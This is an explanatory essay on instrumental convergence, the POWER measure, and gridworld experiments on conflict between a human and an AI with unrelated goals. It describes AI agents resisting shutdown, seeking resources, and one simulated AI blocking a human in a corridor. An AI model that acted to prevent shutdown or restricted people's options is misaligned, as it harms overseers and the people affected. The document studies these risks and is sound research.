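# Independent goals and instrumental conflict between a human and an AI over options and resources

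## Goals, options and power when two agents share a world

Instrumental conflict is conflict over means between agents whose goals are unrelated. For example, a person and a robot are working in a small warehouse. The person wants a parcel from the far shelf, and the robot's job is to count the boxes by the door. Neither goal involves the other agent, and both could be fully achieved. But the aisle is only wide enough for one of them, so while the robot stands at the entrance and counts, it blocks the person, even though it isn't opposed to the person getting the parcel.

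AI safety researchers study such cases to learn whether an AI system that wants nothing bad for people, and whose goal is unrelated to theirs, could still leave them worse off. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo tested a version of this question in 2022. In a sequence of posts, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, they asked whether AIs that learn faster than humans will compete with humans by default. In the small simulated worlds they tried, the agents with unrelated goals mostly did compete. Explaining what they mean by "compete" requires some terms, most of which are older than the experiments.

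### How two goals can relate

An agent's terminal goal is what the agent wants for its own sake. Two agents have identical goals if every outcome is worth as much to one as to the other. They have opposed goals if one can gain only what the other loses, as in chess. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game, because the players' rewards add up to the same total in every outcome.

Independent goals are statistically unrelated, so knowing everything about one agent's goal would not help someone guess the other's. Independence is a property of how the goals are chosen. Harris and Suo draw the two agents' goals at random so that neither draw carries information about the other, though any single pair may still happen to agree or clash. Agents with independent goals can still care about what the other does. The person in the warehouse had no interest in the box count but a strong interest in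 where the robot stood.

If a human and an AI have identical goals, the human should welcome an increase in the AI's freedom of action, since the AI will use it for something the human also wants. If their goals are opposed, the human has good reason to restrict that freedom. Independent goals seem to fall midway between these cases, so one might guess that the AI's extra freedom would help the human as often as it hurts, with no net effect on average.

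### Ends and means

Instrumental value is the worth of a situation as a means to an end. Money is the standard example. A person who has no idea what they will want in ten years can still be confident that they would rather have savings than not.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first sustained defence of the claim that AI systems with very different ends would value the same means. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a chess robot. The robot will act to prevent being turned off, because it would then play no more chess, which is a terrible outcome by its own standard. It would also do better with more space, time, energy and matter, as would a system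 with almost any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and form. His instrumental convergence thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. ("Final" is his word for terminal.) His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, sharper thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can have excellent instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

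Bostrom claims both that power would help an agent reach its goal and that the agent will seek power. Philosophers still dispute the step from the first claim to the second, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges those who take it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, granting the thesis an "important kernel of truth", but it argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis predicts nothing about what the agent will do. Bostrom himself wrote that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". His examples mostly concern a single agent facing a passive world, which leaves open what happens when two agents value the same means.

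### States, rewards and policies

To get further than examples, researchers use a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process. Its parts are simple.

A **state** is a full description of the world at one moment. When two agents share the world, the state includes both of them and is usually called a joint state. In each state the agent picks an **action**, and a fixed rule gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state.

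A **reward function**, R, assigns a number to every state. It represents the agent's terminal goal, and saying that an agent in such a model "wants" something means only that its reward function scores that thing highly. A **policy** is a rule that specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

The last component is the **discount factor**, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far ahead the agent plans. The value of a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ. With γ = 0.01, a reward two steps away keeps one ten-thousandth of its value, so the agent in effect looks one move ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value.

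Each state s has an optimal value, V*(s), which is the total discounted reward an agent will collect if it starts in s and follows the best policy for its reward function. This total includes the reward of s itself.

### A formula for being well placed

V* tells us how good a state is for one goal. Instrumental value is supposed to be about many goals. Alexander Turner's group got from one to the other by averaging. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with a view familiar from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They then define the POWER of a state (the capitals mark the formal quantity) as

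POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

It may help to picture an agent who will find out tomorrow what it wants and has to decide today where to stand.

The E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The formula assumes the agent acts optimally for each one, so it measures what the position allows. It subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for starting in s, which reflects luck rather than control over the future.

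The fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, puts POWER on the same scale as the rewards. If an agent receives the same reward r at every step from the next one on, its discounted total is γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying this total by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. POWER is thus a kind of average reward per future step, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

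Now take a very short-sighted agent, with γ close to 0. Only the next step matters, so its POWER is the reward it can expect from the best state within one move. Say it can reach n states, and the reward of each is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws fall below some number x is xⁿ. The expected value of the largest draw is therefore the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which comes to

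1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

An agent has a POWER of 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, and 4/5 with four. Each option is still worth 1/2 on average, so the gain comes entirely from being able to choose once the rewards are known. The gain from each additional option shrinks quickly, from 1/6 for the second to 1/30 for the fifth.

For agents that look further ahead, it matters whether they can keep an option once they have taken it. Turner and colleagues work through some small cases with the same uniform rewards. A state that the agent can never leave, such as permanent shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2 at every γ. A state where the agent can either stay, or move next door and stay there, has 2/3 at every γ. If the state next door instead sends the agent straight back, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is near 2/3 for the most short-sighted agent and falls towards 7/12 for the most patient one,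 because a patient agent gets less out of a good state that it can occupy only every other turn.

Turner and colleagues went on to prove that in environments with certain symmetries, seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but how the theorem bears on real AI systems is disputed. The definition of POWER also rests on a substantial assumption about which goals to average over, and they point out that POWER is sensitive to this choice. If the only goal on the list is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. The example draws goals uniformly, which assumes no knowledge of what the agent will want. That is a reasonable starting point, but it poorly describes any system trained for a purpose.

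POWER also sometimes differs from what people ordinarily mean by power. A machine that is very good at making paperclips and very bad at everything else would have low POWER, though people around it might well call it powerful. And an agent that has settled on a goal will often use up its options in reaching it, as a person does when they put their savings into a house, so agents have high POWER mainly before that stage.

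### One agent on a grid

Harris and Suo studied POWER with a single agent before they put two together. They used gridworlds, which are boards of cells where an agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay in place, at each step. They generated many random reward functions, drawing each state's reward uniformly between 0 and 1, then computed the optimal policy for each function and averaged the results for every cell. Gladstone AI later released the code as POWERplay.

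On a three-by-three board, the centre has more POWER than a corner. Every cell is within two moves of the centre, while the farthest cell from a corner is four moves away. For a very short-sighted agent, a cell with n options has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A corner has three options (two moves, or staying put), so its POWER is 3/4. An edge cell has four options and a POWER of 4/5, and the centre has five options and a POWER of 5/6.

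In a maze with γ = 0.01, Harris and Suo found that POWER was lowest at dead ends, higher in corridors and highest at junctions. This fits the rule, since a dead end offers two options, a corridor three and a three-way junction four. All junctions scored about the same, because the agent sees only one move ahead, and at that distance a junction near the edge of the maze looks the same as one in the middle.

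At longer horizons, POWER depends on more than the number of local options. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with the same number of local options. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right of the maze from one junction, but can reach any cell within seven steps from the other. At γ = 0.99 this difference matters, and high POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. High POWER also shifted from many local junctions to a few central cells on a larger, more irregular grid of 220 cells.

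The word "gathers" describes how cells compare with each other at a given horizon. POWER itself rises everywhere on these grids as the agent becomes more patient, since a patient agent can walk to a distant good cell and stay there. For a far-sighted agent, the central cells have the most POWER, but the differences between cells can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, that is one hundredth per step, so two cells ten moves apart differ by at most a tenth.

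Harris and Suo nonetheless suggested that if far-sighted agents all rank the same few cells highest, several of them might compete for those cells. They added that experiments with a single agent cannot support a firm conclusion about competition.

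## The case that independent goals are enough for conflict

In the two-agent posts of *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo add a second agent to the grid, so that one agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. Earlier theoretical work had covered players with fully opposed goals, where conflict is expected. In all five of the settings Harris and Suo published, independent goals were enough to produce conflict over means, because positions that were good for the AI's prospects tended to be bad for the human's. They named this effect instrumental misalignment-by-default.

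### The human learns first

POWER, as Turner and colleagues defined it, assumes an agent that acts optimally. This is a problem when there are two agents, because the best policy for one depends on what the other does. The definition could instead assume a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies such that neither agent could do better by changing its own policy alone, but a game can have several of these. For example, two people who keep meeting in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Both habits are stable, but if one person has an office door on the left, the two habits aren't worth the same to that person. A definition of POWER that relied on equilibrium could therefore give one state several values, with no way to choose between them.

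Harris and Suo get a single answer by making the agents learn one after the other:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI. Each gives every joint state a random score between 0 and 1.
2. Let the AI move at random, with equal probability for each available move, and find the human's optimal policy in that world.
3. Freeze the human's policy.
4. Find the AI's optimal policy against the frozen human.
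5. For every joint state, calculate how much discounted reward each agent would collect from there if both followed these policies.
6. Repeat with many new pairs of reward functions, and average.

Steps 2 and 4 involve "learning" only in a loose sense. A standard algorithm, value iteration, calculates the best policy for each reward function, without trial and error or a neural network.

In *Instrumental convergence*, the last post of the sequence, Harris and Suo (2022) justify the order of the steps by differences in speed. Humans learn so much faster than evolution works that nature seems to stand still. They expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than humans that humans will seem to stand still to it. The randomly moving AI in step 2 represents an AI that nobody has built yet, whose components are still just part of the natural world.

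The procedure gives each agent its own version of POWER. Write H for the human and A for the AI, and π for a policy:

POWER_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_A(s | π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)]

V_H is the total discounted reward the human collects from joint state s when the human follows π_H and the AI follows π_A, and V_A is the corresponding total for the AI. The average E now runs over pairs of reward functions. Otherwise, the formulas match the single-agent one.

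The formulas look similar but treat the agents differently. The AI's policy is the best reply to the human it faces, whereas the human's policy was the best reply to an earlier AI that moved at random. POWER_H therefore measures how well the human does against an AI it did not prepare for, with no chance to adapt. Harris and Suo intend this, since they want to model an AI that dominates. In the discussion under the second post, Harris agreed that the set-up suits that limiting case better than the period leading up to it.

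Using a random AI in step 2 is also a choice. In early, unpublished tests, Harris and Suo found that the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human learned. If the AI followed a fixed routine during that time, the human was usually more vulnerable to the optimised AI later. Every two-agent result in the sequence uses the random version.

### Nine cells and 81 joint states

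The smallest board is a three-by-three grid. Each agent can stand in any of the nine cells, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and pass through each other, so neither can block the other the way the robot did in the warehouse. They affect each other only through the rewards. Each reward function scores joint states, so whenever the AI moves, the value of every cell changes for the human.

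Three of the joint states are enough to show the pattern: both agents in corners, the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and both agents in the centre.

When the agents have identical goals, the human has the least POWER when both agents are in corners, more when only the human is in the centre, and the most when both are in the centre. The AI's options therefore help the human, and slightly more than the human's own options do. The human's POWER is 0.9206 with the human in the top-left corner and the AI in the centre, but 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner. Harris and Suo interpret this as the human trusting the AI to look after its interests better than it could itself, but the training order could explain the result more mechanically. The human chose its moves assuming the AI would move at random, while the AI chose its moves knowing exactly what the human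 would do. An extra option is worth more to the better-informed agent, and when both agents want the same thing, the human shares the benefit.

Harris and Suo compare the agents over the whole board by calculating the POWER correlation, α, which is the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's POWER across all joint states. At α = 1, both agents' POWERs rank the states in the same order. A negative α means that states with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other. With identical goals, α must be exactly 1 on any board, because both agents receive the same reward at the same moment and so have equal POWER in every state.

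One reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might arm themselves against each other, since neither could be sure what the other intended. Harris replied that the model barely addresses this. In the model, the AI knows the human's policy perfectly, and the human never considers that there might be an AI.

With independent goals, the order changes. The human has the most POWER when it is at the centre and the AI is in a corner, less when they share the centre, and least when both are in corners. Moving the AI from a corner to the centre reduces the human's POWER, even though the AI is indifferent to the human's goal and cannot physically obstruct the human. The AI has more POWER at the centre than at an edge, and more at an edge than in a corner. Over all 81 joint states, α is about −0.5.

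The human's own position still affects its POWER more than the AI's position does, since the human has more POWER when both agents are in the centre than when both are in corners. The conflict is oddly one-sided, because the AI's POWER hardly changes with the human's position. The AI does best in the centre, where the human would rather it wasn't, but it would gain almost nothing by driving the human into a corner. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly from any starting point. They saw the same pattern fairly often in other runs, though not always.

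In their terms, two agents are instrumentally misaligned by default if giving them independent goals is enough to make α negative. They add that such agents will, in expectation, compete, which goes beyond what they measured. α compares how useful positions are to each agent, averaged over many goals, and it counts each joint state once, however rarely the agents would visit it. Each simulated agent pursues the reward function it has drawn, not POWER, and the human, whose policy was fixed before the AI arrived, does nothing to keep the AI out of the centre. The grid does show that a human who could choose where the AI stood, before knowing either agent's goal, would have a reason to put it in a corner.

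Agents can also compete over particular things even when α isn't negative. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, a video game about mining and building. The friends may gain so much from building together that what is good for one is mostly good for the other, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't have it.

### How much agreement removes the clash

If α is −0.5 for unrelated goals and 1 for identical ones, it must cross zero in between. On the three-by-three grid, Harris and Suo varied the reward correlation, β, which is 0 for independent goals and 1 for identical ones. They found that α reaches zero at a β of about 0.2. When β is between 0 and that point, the agents partly agree about ends but are still instrumentally misaligned.

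How they produced the intermediate values of β affects what the number means. To get a reward correlation of β, they drew a pair of identical reward functions with probability β, and a pair of independent ones otherwise. Neither agent's policy depends on β, so the POWER of each state is just a weighted average of its values at the two extremes:

POWER(β) = β · POWER(1) + (1 − β) · POWER(0)

At β = 0.2, the AI has exactly the human's goal one time in five, and otherwise has a goal unrelated to the human's. The experiment never includes an AI whose goal is roughly right. This is a strange way to model partial success at alignment, since one would expect a developer who partly succeeds to end up with an AI that shares some of what people want and misses the rest. A different mixing scheme, such as making each of the AI's rewards a blend of the human's reward and a random number, could put the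 threshold elsewhere. Harris and Suo say that the shape of the curve depends strongly on the scheme.

They also warn against using correlation to measure alignment in any real application. Two reward functions can agree about nearly all outcomes even though the AI's most preferred outcomes are among the human's worst. An AI that optimises well would pursue those outcomes, and nobody could tell this from a high β.

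Harris and Suo call the effort needed to reach a correlation of 0.2 "non-trivial", which seems fair. Jeremie Harris goes further in *New Research*, his notes to a podcast episode on the work, where he writes that preventing competition between humans and advanced AI may require "extreme precision" in system design. He and his guest, Edouard Harris, are both co-founders of Gladstone AI. The sweep over β does not support his claim, because a correlation of 0.2 is weak by most standards and was enough on this grid to bring α up to zero. The warning about disagreement at the top is a better argument for precision, but Harris and Suo did not test it.

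### A maze, with and without collisions

The result might be a quirk of the nine-cell board's small size. In the last post, Harris and Suo moved the agents to the 31-cell maze from their single-agent work, where two agents have 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They kept the goals independent throughout, so there is no β threshold for the maze.

Harris and Suo began with short-sighted agents, at γ = 0.1, for which a reward two steps away counts a tenth as much as one on the next step. The human has the most POWER when it is at a junction and the AI is in a dead end. In two joint states that differ only in the AI's position, the human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and about 4% lower, at 0.653, when the AI is at a junction, where it has more moves. The correlation α is about −0.54 here, but it measures how consistently the two agents' prospects diverge, not how much either stands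 to gain or lose.

Next they added a physical interaction by forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell. This removes the 31 joint states in which they overlap and leaves 930. Now an agent in a corridor really is an obstacle, as in the warehouse. They ran both versions of the maze again with far-sighted agents, at γ = 0.99, and obtained these values of α:

| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
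|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four values are negative, but the conflict between short-sighted agents was milder when they could block each other. The two joint states from before show why. When the AI is in the corridor, it is right next to the human, and under the new rule it blocks the human's way to the left. The human's POWER in that state drops from 0.680 to 0.640. When the AI is at the junction, the human's POWER barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651, so the human is now better off with the AI there. The AI also has less POWER when the two are adjacent, so both agents benefit from being apart, and this small shared interest raises α.

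Looking further ahead also weakened the conflict as long as the agents could pass through each other, with α going from −0.54 to −0.32. This is somewhat unexpected, because the single-agent boards suggested that far-sighted agents would compete for a few central cells. In the maze, the far-sighted human does have more POWER near the middle, and less when the AI is near the middle, so the two do compete for it. But their conflict is weaker overall than between agents that barely look past their next move. Harris and Suo report this difference without explaining it.

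### Blocking the corridor

The figure for far-sighted agents that cannot share a cell is back at −0.45, for a reason not seen on the earlier boards. The upper right of the maze has a dead-end corridor, and the human can't get out of it if the AI stands at the entrance. Harris and Suo found that the human's POWER is much lower in two of the corridor's cells when the AI is two steps away from being able to block the exit. The AI's POWER is highest in those same joint states.

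On the nine-cell board the AI had almost nothing to gain from the human's misfortune, but here it gains directly from being able to restrict the human. Harris and Suo do not explain why the AI benefits from trapping the human. Presumably it benefits because they make its reward depend on where both agents are, so controlling where the human can go gives the AI more control over what determines its reward.

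To block the human, the AI has to stand still at the mouth of the corridor and give up its own freedom to move. In the comments on the first post, a reader asked about a similar bargaining tactic, in which a buyer who would pay up to $10,000 for a used car publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000. The commitment leaves the buyer with fewer options but a stronger position. Harris pointed to the corridor as a case of the same kind, but added that on average the AI has more POWER when it keeps its own options open than when it is actually blocking the human. The AI benefits from being close enough to block if its goal turns out to require it.

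As Harris and Suo raised γ, they saw no advantage to the AI from blocking until somewhere above 0.9, where it emerged over a short range. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and 90% at γ = 0.99. A threshold makes sense for any one goal, since blocking uses up some of the AI's moves now and benefits it over many later ones. It is less obvious why the average over many random goals should change so fast, and the change surprised Harris and Suo. They noticed it while preparing their figures and did not publish the data. If such jumps turn out to be common, experiments with short-sighted agents will be a poor guide to what slightly more far-sighted ones do.

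### Existence proofs and later work

Harris and Suo call their results "existence proofs" of several interesting phenomena, based on anecdotal examples and not on a systematic investigation. One example is enough to show that unrelated goals can put two agents' prospects in conflict, even when neither can touch the other, but not to show how often that happens. The posts describe a handful of the hundreds of experiments the two ran, and readers can't tell how the rest came out. Harris and Suo think the effect is fairly robust, but they say they could be wrong, and that it would be good news if they were.

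They would also like someone to vary the rewards and the physical interaction. Their rewards are uniform random numbers, whereas real-world rewards are sparser, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. The ban on sharing a cell was the simplest physical interaction they could think of. They especially wanted to find settings in which independent goals do not lead to misalignment, because those might suggest how to avoid it.

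Harris and Suo released the POWERplay code later that month to make this kind of follow-up easy. It can reproduce every figure in the sequence, and they expected a graduate student who knew some Python to repeat their experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. Although the result is so easy to check, four years later no independent group seems to have published a replication or any other study that uses the code. This doesn't count against the finding, but the claim that the effect is robust still rests on their own report.

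The closest later work, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), starts from a different question. It studies an AI assistant that serves one person while a bystander pursues a different goal in the same space. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find a slot. The assistant does this without any hostility toward the team, because its objective doesn't include their plans.

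Yang and colleagues measure the damage with a quantity called empowerment, which, unlike POWER, involves no goals. Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions over the next few steps and the state of the world afterwards, which means how much someone could learn about that state by knowing what the person did. If an assistant has arranged things so that all of a bystander's possible actions lead to the same state, the bystander's empowerment is zero, even if that state is pleasant.

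Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates gridworlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a target cell, and when one of them reaches it, a new target appears elsewhere. Boxes block their paths. The assistant can push or pull boxes, or in some versions move any box on the board. Yang and colleagues train it to maximise the user's empowerment without giving it either person's goal. They then compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

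They also prove a theorem about when the bystander loses. Suppose the trained assistant favours actions that help the user and harm the bystander by at least δ each, and takes them more often than the reference assistant by a total of η. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, the bystander ends up worse off whenever ηδ is greater than ε. This is close to restating that the bystander loses when the losses outweigh the gains, and it gives no reason to expect that they will.

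The experiments are more informative. Although the assistant had no reason to harm anyone, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. These percentages measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much it lost.

This does not replicate Harris and Suo's result, because the assistant's goal is far from random. Its goal is to keep one person's options open in a cramped space, which may make conflict with the other person's options more likely than an arbitrary goal would. Yang and colleagues also hold both people's behaviour fixed while the assistant learns, so the bystander cannot respond, which is a weakness of Harris and Suo's design too.

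The AI in Harris and Suo's POWER experiments always plays optimally for a randomly drawn goal. Yang and colleagues instead gave their assistants different objectives and different abilities. They found that the rate of disempowerment changed greatly with the objective, even on identical layouts, and that more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

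## Why the AI's options cost the human something

On the nine-cell board, the human lost POWER when the AI moved to the centre, although the AI could affect the human only by changing the rewards attached to each cell. This influence over rewards explains why the AI's moves matter to the human, but not why they should hurt, since a new set of random rewards is as likely to be better as worse. Harris and Suo did not publish a case small enough to solve by hand, but a single-step game is enough to show why.

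### A game with one step

Suppose a person is deciding whether to work in the kitchen or the study, and a cleaning robot is about to start either upstairs or downstairs. The robot is noisy, so how well the person's morning goes depends on both choices. Each of the four combinations gives the person a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gives the robot a separate reward drawn the same way. As in the experiments, the person chooses expecting the robot to move at random, and the robot, which knows what the person will do, picks its best reply. Only the next step counts, so an agent's POWER is the reward it can expect, averaged over the goals it might have.

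If the robot can only clean downstairs, the human picks the better of two outcomes. The expected value of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3, so the human's POWER is 2/3. The AI has no choice, so if its goal is independent of the human's, its POWER is 1/2.

Once the AI has its second move, each of the human's moves can lead to two outcomes, and the human doesn't control which. If working in the kitchen can yield reward a or b, and working in the study c or d, the best the human can do is pick the room with the higher average reward, (a + b)/2 or (c + d)/2.

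The larger of two quantities with the same mean is, on average, that mean plus half the expected gap between them. For two single draws the expected gap is 1/3, which gives 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3, as before. For the two averages, the gap is |a + b − c − d|/2. Since 1 − c and 1 − d are also uniform draws, this gap behaves exactly like |S − 2|/2, where S is the sum of four uniform draws. The expected distance of S from 2 is 2 · (2⁵ − 4)/5! = 7/15. The expected gap is therefore 7/30, and the move the human picks is worth, on average,

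1/2 + 7/60 = 37/60 ≈ 0.617

The AI then takes whichever of the two remaining outcomes scores higher on its own goal. If the goals are independent, this outcome is equally likely to be the better or the worse one for the human, so the human gets 37/60 on average. The AI averages 2/3 because it chooses between two draws.

If the goals are identical, the AI always picks the better outcome for the human. Two uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average, so the better one is on average 1/6 above their midpoint. Choosing the move with the higher average doesn't change this expected difference, because the distribution is symmetric. The human therefore gets 37/60 + 10/60 = 47/60, or about 0.783, on average. If the goals are opposed, the AI always picks the worse outcome, and the human gets 37/60 − 10/60 = 27/60, or 0.45.

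| Goals | Human's POWER: AI has one move | Human's POWER: AI has two moves | AI's POWER: one move | AI's POWER: two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.667 | 0.783 | 0.667 | 0.783 |
| Independent | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Opposed | 0.667 | 0.450 | 0.333 | 0.550 |

### Losing control

When the goals are independent, an extra option for the AI lowers the human's average result from 40/60 to 37/60. That is exactly halfway between the 27/60 the human gets when the goals are opposed and the 47/60 when they are identical. The human is worse off because the 40/60 it started from is above this midpoint.

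The human loses 3/60 from the AI's second move, whatever the AI's goal is, because the human no longer decides the outcome alone. Depending on that goal, the AI's choice can also add or subtract up to 10/60. When the AI's goal is independent of the human's, its choices help and hurt the human equally often, so these effects cancel out and the human's average loss is 3/60.

The human loses because its own two moves have become more alike. Good and bad outcomes tend to average out within each move, so the human gains less by choosing between them. If the AI has four moves, the human's POWER falls to about 0.58. As the number of AI moves grows, the human's POWER approaches 1/2, which is what it would have with no choice at all.

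The human has not lost access to any outcome, and the number of possible outcomes has risen from two to four. Yang and colleagues make a related point about older measures of an AI's side effects, some of which are based only on which states remain reachable. These measures would show no loss when a state remains reachable but the person's own actions have little to do with reaching it. Yang and colleagues' own measure, empowerment, would show a loss in that case.

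A robot that chose its floor by tossing a coin would leave the human with the same 37/60. In this game, with independent goals, the human's loss comes from the AI having options, regardless of how well the AI uses them to pursue its goal.

### How much agreement the human needs

The same game shows how closely the goals must agree before the human benefits from the AI's second move. If the AI has exactly the human's goal with probability β and an unrelated goal otherwise, as in the experiments, the human's POWER is

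β · 47/60 + (1 − β) · 37/60 = (37 + 10β)/60

This exceeds 40/60 only when β is greater than 0.3.

That way of mixing goals was a strange model of partial agreement. In another model, the AI's reward for each outcome is a weighted average of the human's reward and an unrelated uniform draw. The human then breaks even when the human's reward has a weight of one quarter, which makes the correlation between the two agents' rewards about 0.32, so the threshold hardly changes. The number of AI moves doesn't affect the threshold much either. With the original mixing scheme, it rises from 0.3 towards 1/3 as the AI gets more moves.

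The POWER correlation α, which reached zero at a β of about 0.2 on the nine-cell grid, can be positive while the AI's extra options still leave the human worse off. This happens in the one-step game, which can be treated as four states in which each agent has either one move or two. With independent goals, α over these four states is about −0.17, and it reaches zero at a β of only 0.09. Between 0.09 and 0.3, the agents' POWERs are positively correlated, but a human with two moves would still rather the AI had only one. α is positive in this range because it also reflects how each agent's extra options benefit the other in the remaining states. In this game, a developer who used α to decide when an AI's freedom had become harmless would decide too early.

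### Who can predict whom

By contrast, when goals are independent, the AI's POWER is 2/3 whether the human has one move or two, because the AI knows which move the human will make and picks the better of its own two replies. Similarly, on Harris and Suo's boards, the AI's POWER barely changed with the human's position as long as the agents could pass through each other. So only the human has a reason to restrict the other agent.

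This asymmetry comes entirely from the order in which the agents learn. If the AI had to commit first and the human could respond, the human's POWER would be 2/3 regardless of how many moves the AI had, while the AI's POWER would drop to 37/60. The AI, rather than the human, would then benefit from restricting the other agent.

Knowing the AI's goal would help the human as much as restricting the AI would. The human could then predict the AI's response to each move, so it would again be choosing between two known outcomes, and its POWER would return to 2/3. The AI would lose nothing, because the human's choice would still be unrelated to how well the AI did.

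An earlier definition of POWER for several agents doesn't give either side this advantage. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout, defined a player's POWER as the reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if it replied as well as possible to the other players' fixed strategies. If neither agent in the one-step game knows the other's goal or sees its move, each picks the move with the best average reward and has a POWER of 37/60. Either agent's POWER would rise to 2/3 if the other had only one move. On this definition the conflict is mutual, so the one-sidedness in the experiments comes from the AI's ability to predict the human.

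Stavrianos used this definition to prove that the players' POWERs in a constant-sum game always add up to at least the fixed total reward, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium. For example, two beginners at chess each play so badly that the other could win with the right moves, so both have the power to win even though only one will. As the players improve, they make fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum of their POWERs shrinks towards the total. In the discussion under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this makes collective POWER greatest when everyone plays worst. Turner accepted the implication and thought the ordinary intuition about power was wrong.

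Stavrianos suspected that, more generally, one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss, including when one player is an AI whose goals are roughly unrelated to human ones, but he said he had proved only limiting cases. The one-step game partly supports him. The AI's second move lowers the human's POWER, but the AI gains 10/60 and the human loses 3/60, whereas in a constant-sum game the gain and the loss would be equal.

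### Unrelated goals and separate concerns

The two agents in the one-step game have unrelated goals, but what each one does affects the other.

Suppose instead that each agent's reward depends only on its own move. The person now works in a soundproof room and cares only about which room it is. The human's POWER is 2/3 with two moves and 1/2 with one, whatever the AI can do, and the same holds for the AI. The AI's options don't reduce the human's POWER, and α over the four states is exactly zero. So statistically independent goals produce conflict only if the agents also share outcomes. They always do in the experiments, because every reward is attached to a joint state.

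The experiments may therefore overstate the problem. On the nine-cell board, a single step by the AI can turn the human's favourite cell into its least favourite, whereas most of what people want from a place is still there after someone else in the building moves. If half of the human's reward depends only on its own move and the other half on the joint outcome, the human loses about 0.016 from the AI's second move instead of 0.05. Halving the shared part of the reward therefore cuts the loss by about two-thirds. The β at which the human breaks even also falls, from 0.3 to about 0.19.

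Physical obstruction brings the conflict back even when the agents care about entirely separate things. If the human's reward again depends only on its own cell, and the AI moves into one of the human's two cells for reasons of its own, the human has to take the other cell and its POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2. This loss of 1/6 is more than three times the 1/20 it lost in the original game.

Similar tastes make obstruction worse. If both agents rank the two cells the same way and the AI arrives first, the human is left with the worse cell, which is worth 1/3 on average. Similar tastes are different from identical goals. For example, two people who each want the only window seat for themselves have the same taste but different goals. Identical goals remove the conflict, as shown earlier, because both agents get the same reward from every outcome and so both benefit when either reaches the better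 cell.

When the agents can obstruct each other, the AI is also no longer indifferent to the human's options. If both are choosing between the same two cells and their tastes are unrelated, whoever arrives first gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/2, so each would benefit from keeping the other away. In the maze, too, the AI gained from being able to restrict the human only when the agents could no longer share a cell.

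### The frozen human

The human in the experiments never adapts to the AI, but that isn't why the AI's options hurt the human in the one-step game with independent goals. In that game, the human plans for an AI that moves at random, and the actual AI, whose goal the human doesn't know, is equally likely to make either move. The human's fixed policy is therefore already the best one available to someone who doesn't know the AI's goal.

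The AI's options probably hurt the human more in longer games, because the human has planned for an AI that wanders, while an AI with a goal heads for particular states and tends to stay there. A human who could watch the AI for a while would notice this and plan around it. Nobody has published a version of the grid experiments in which the human relearns after the AI has learned, so it is hard to say how much of the measured conflict would remain if the human could adapt.

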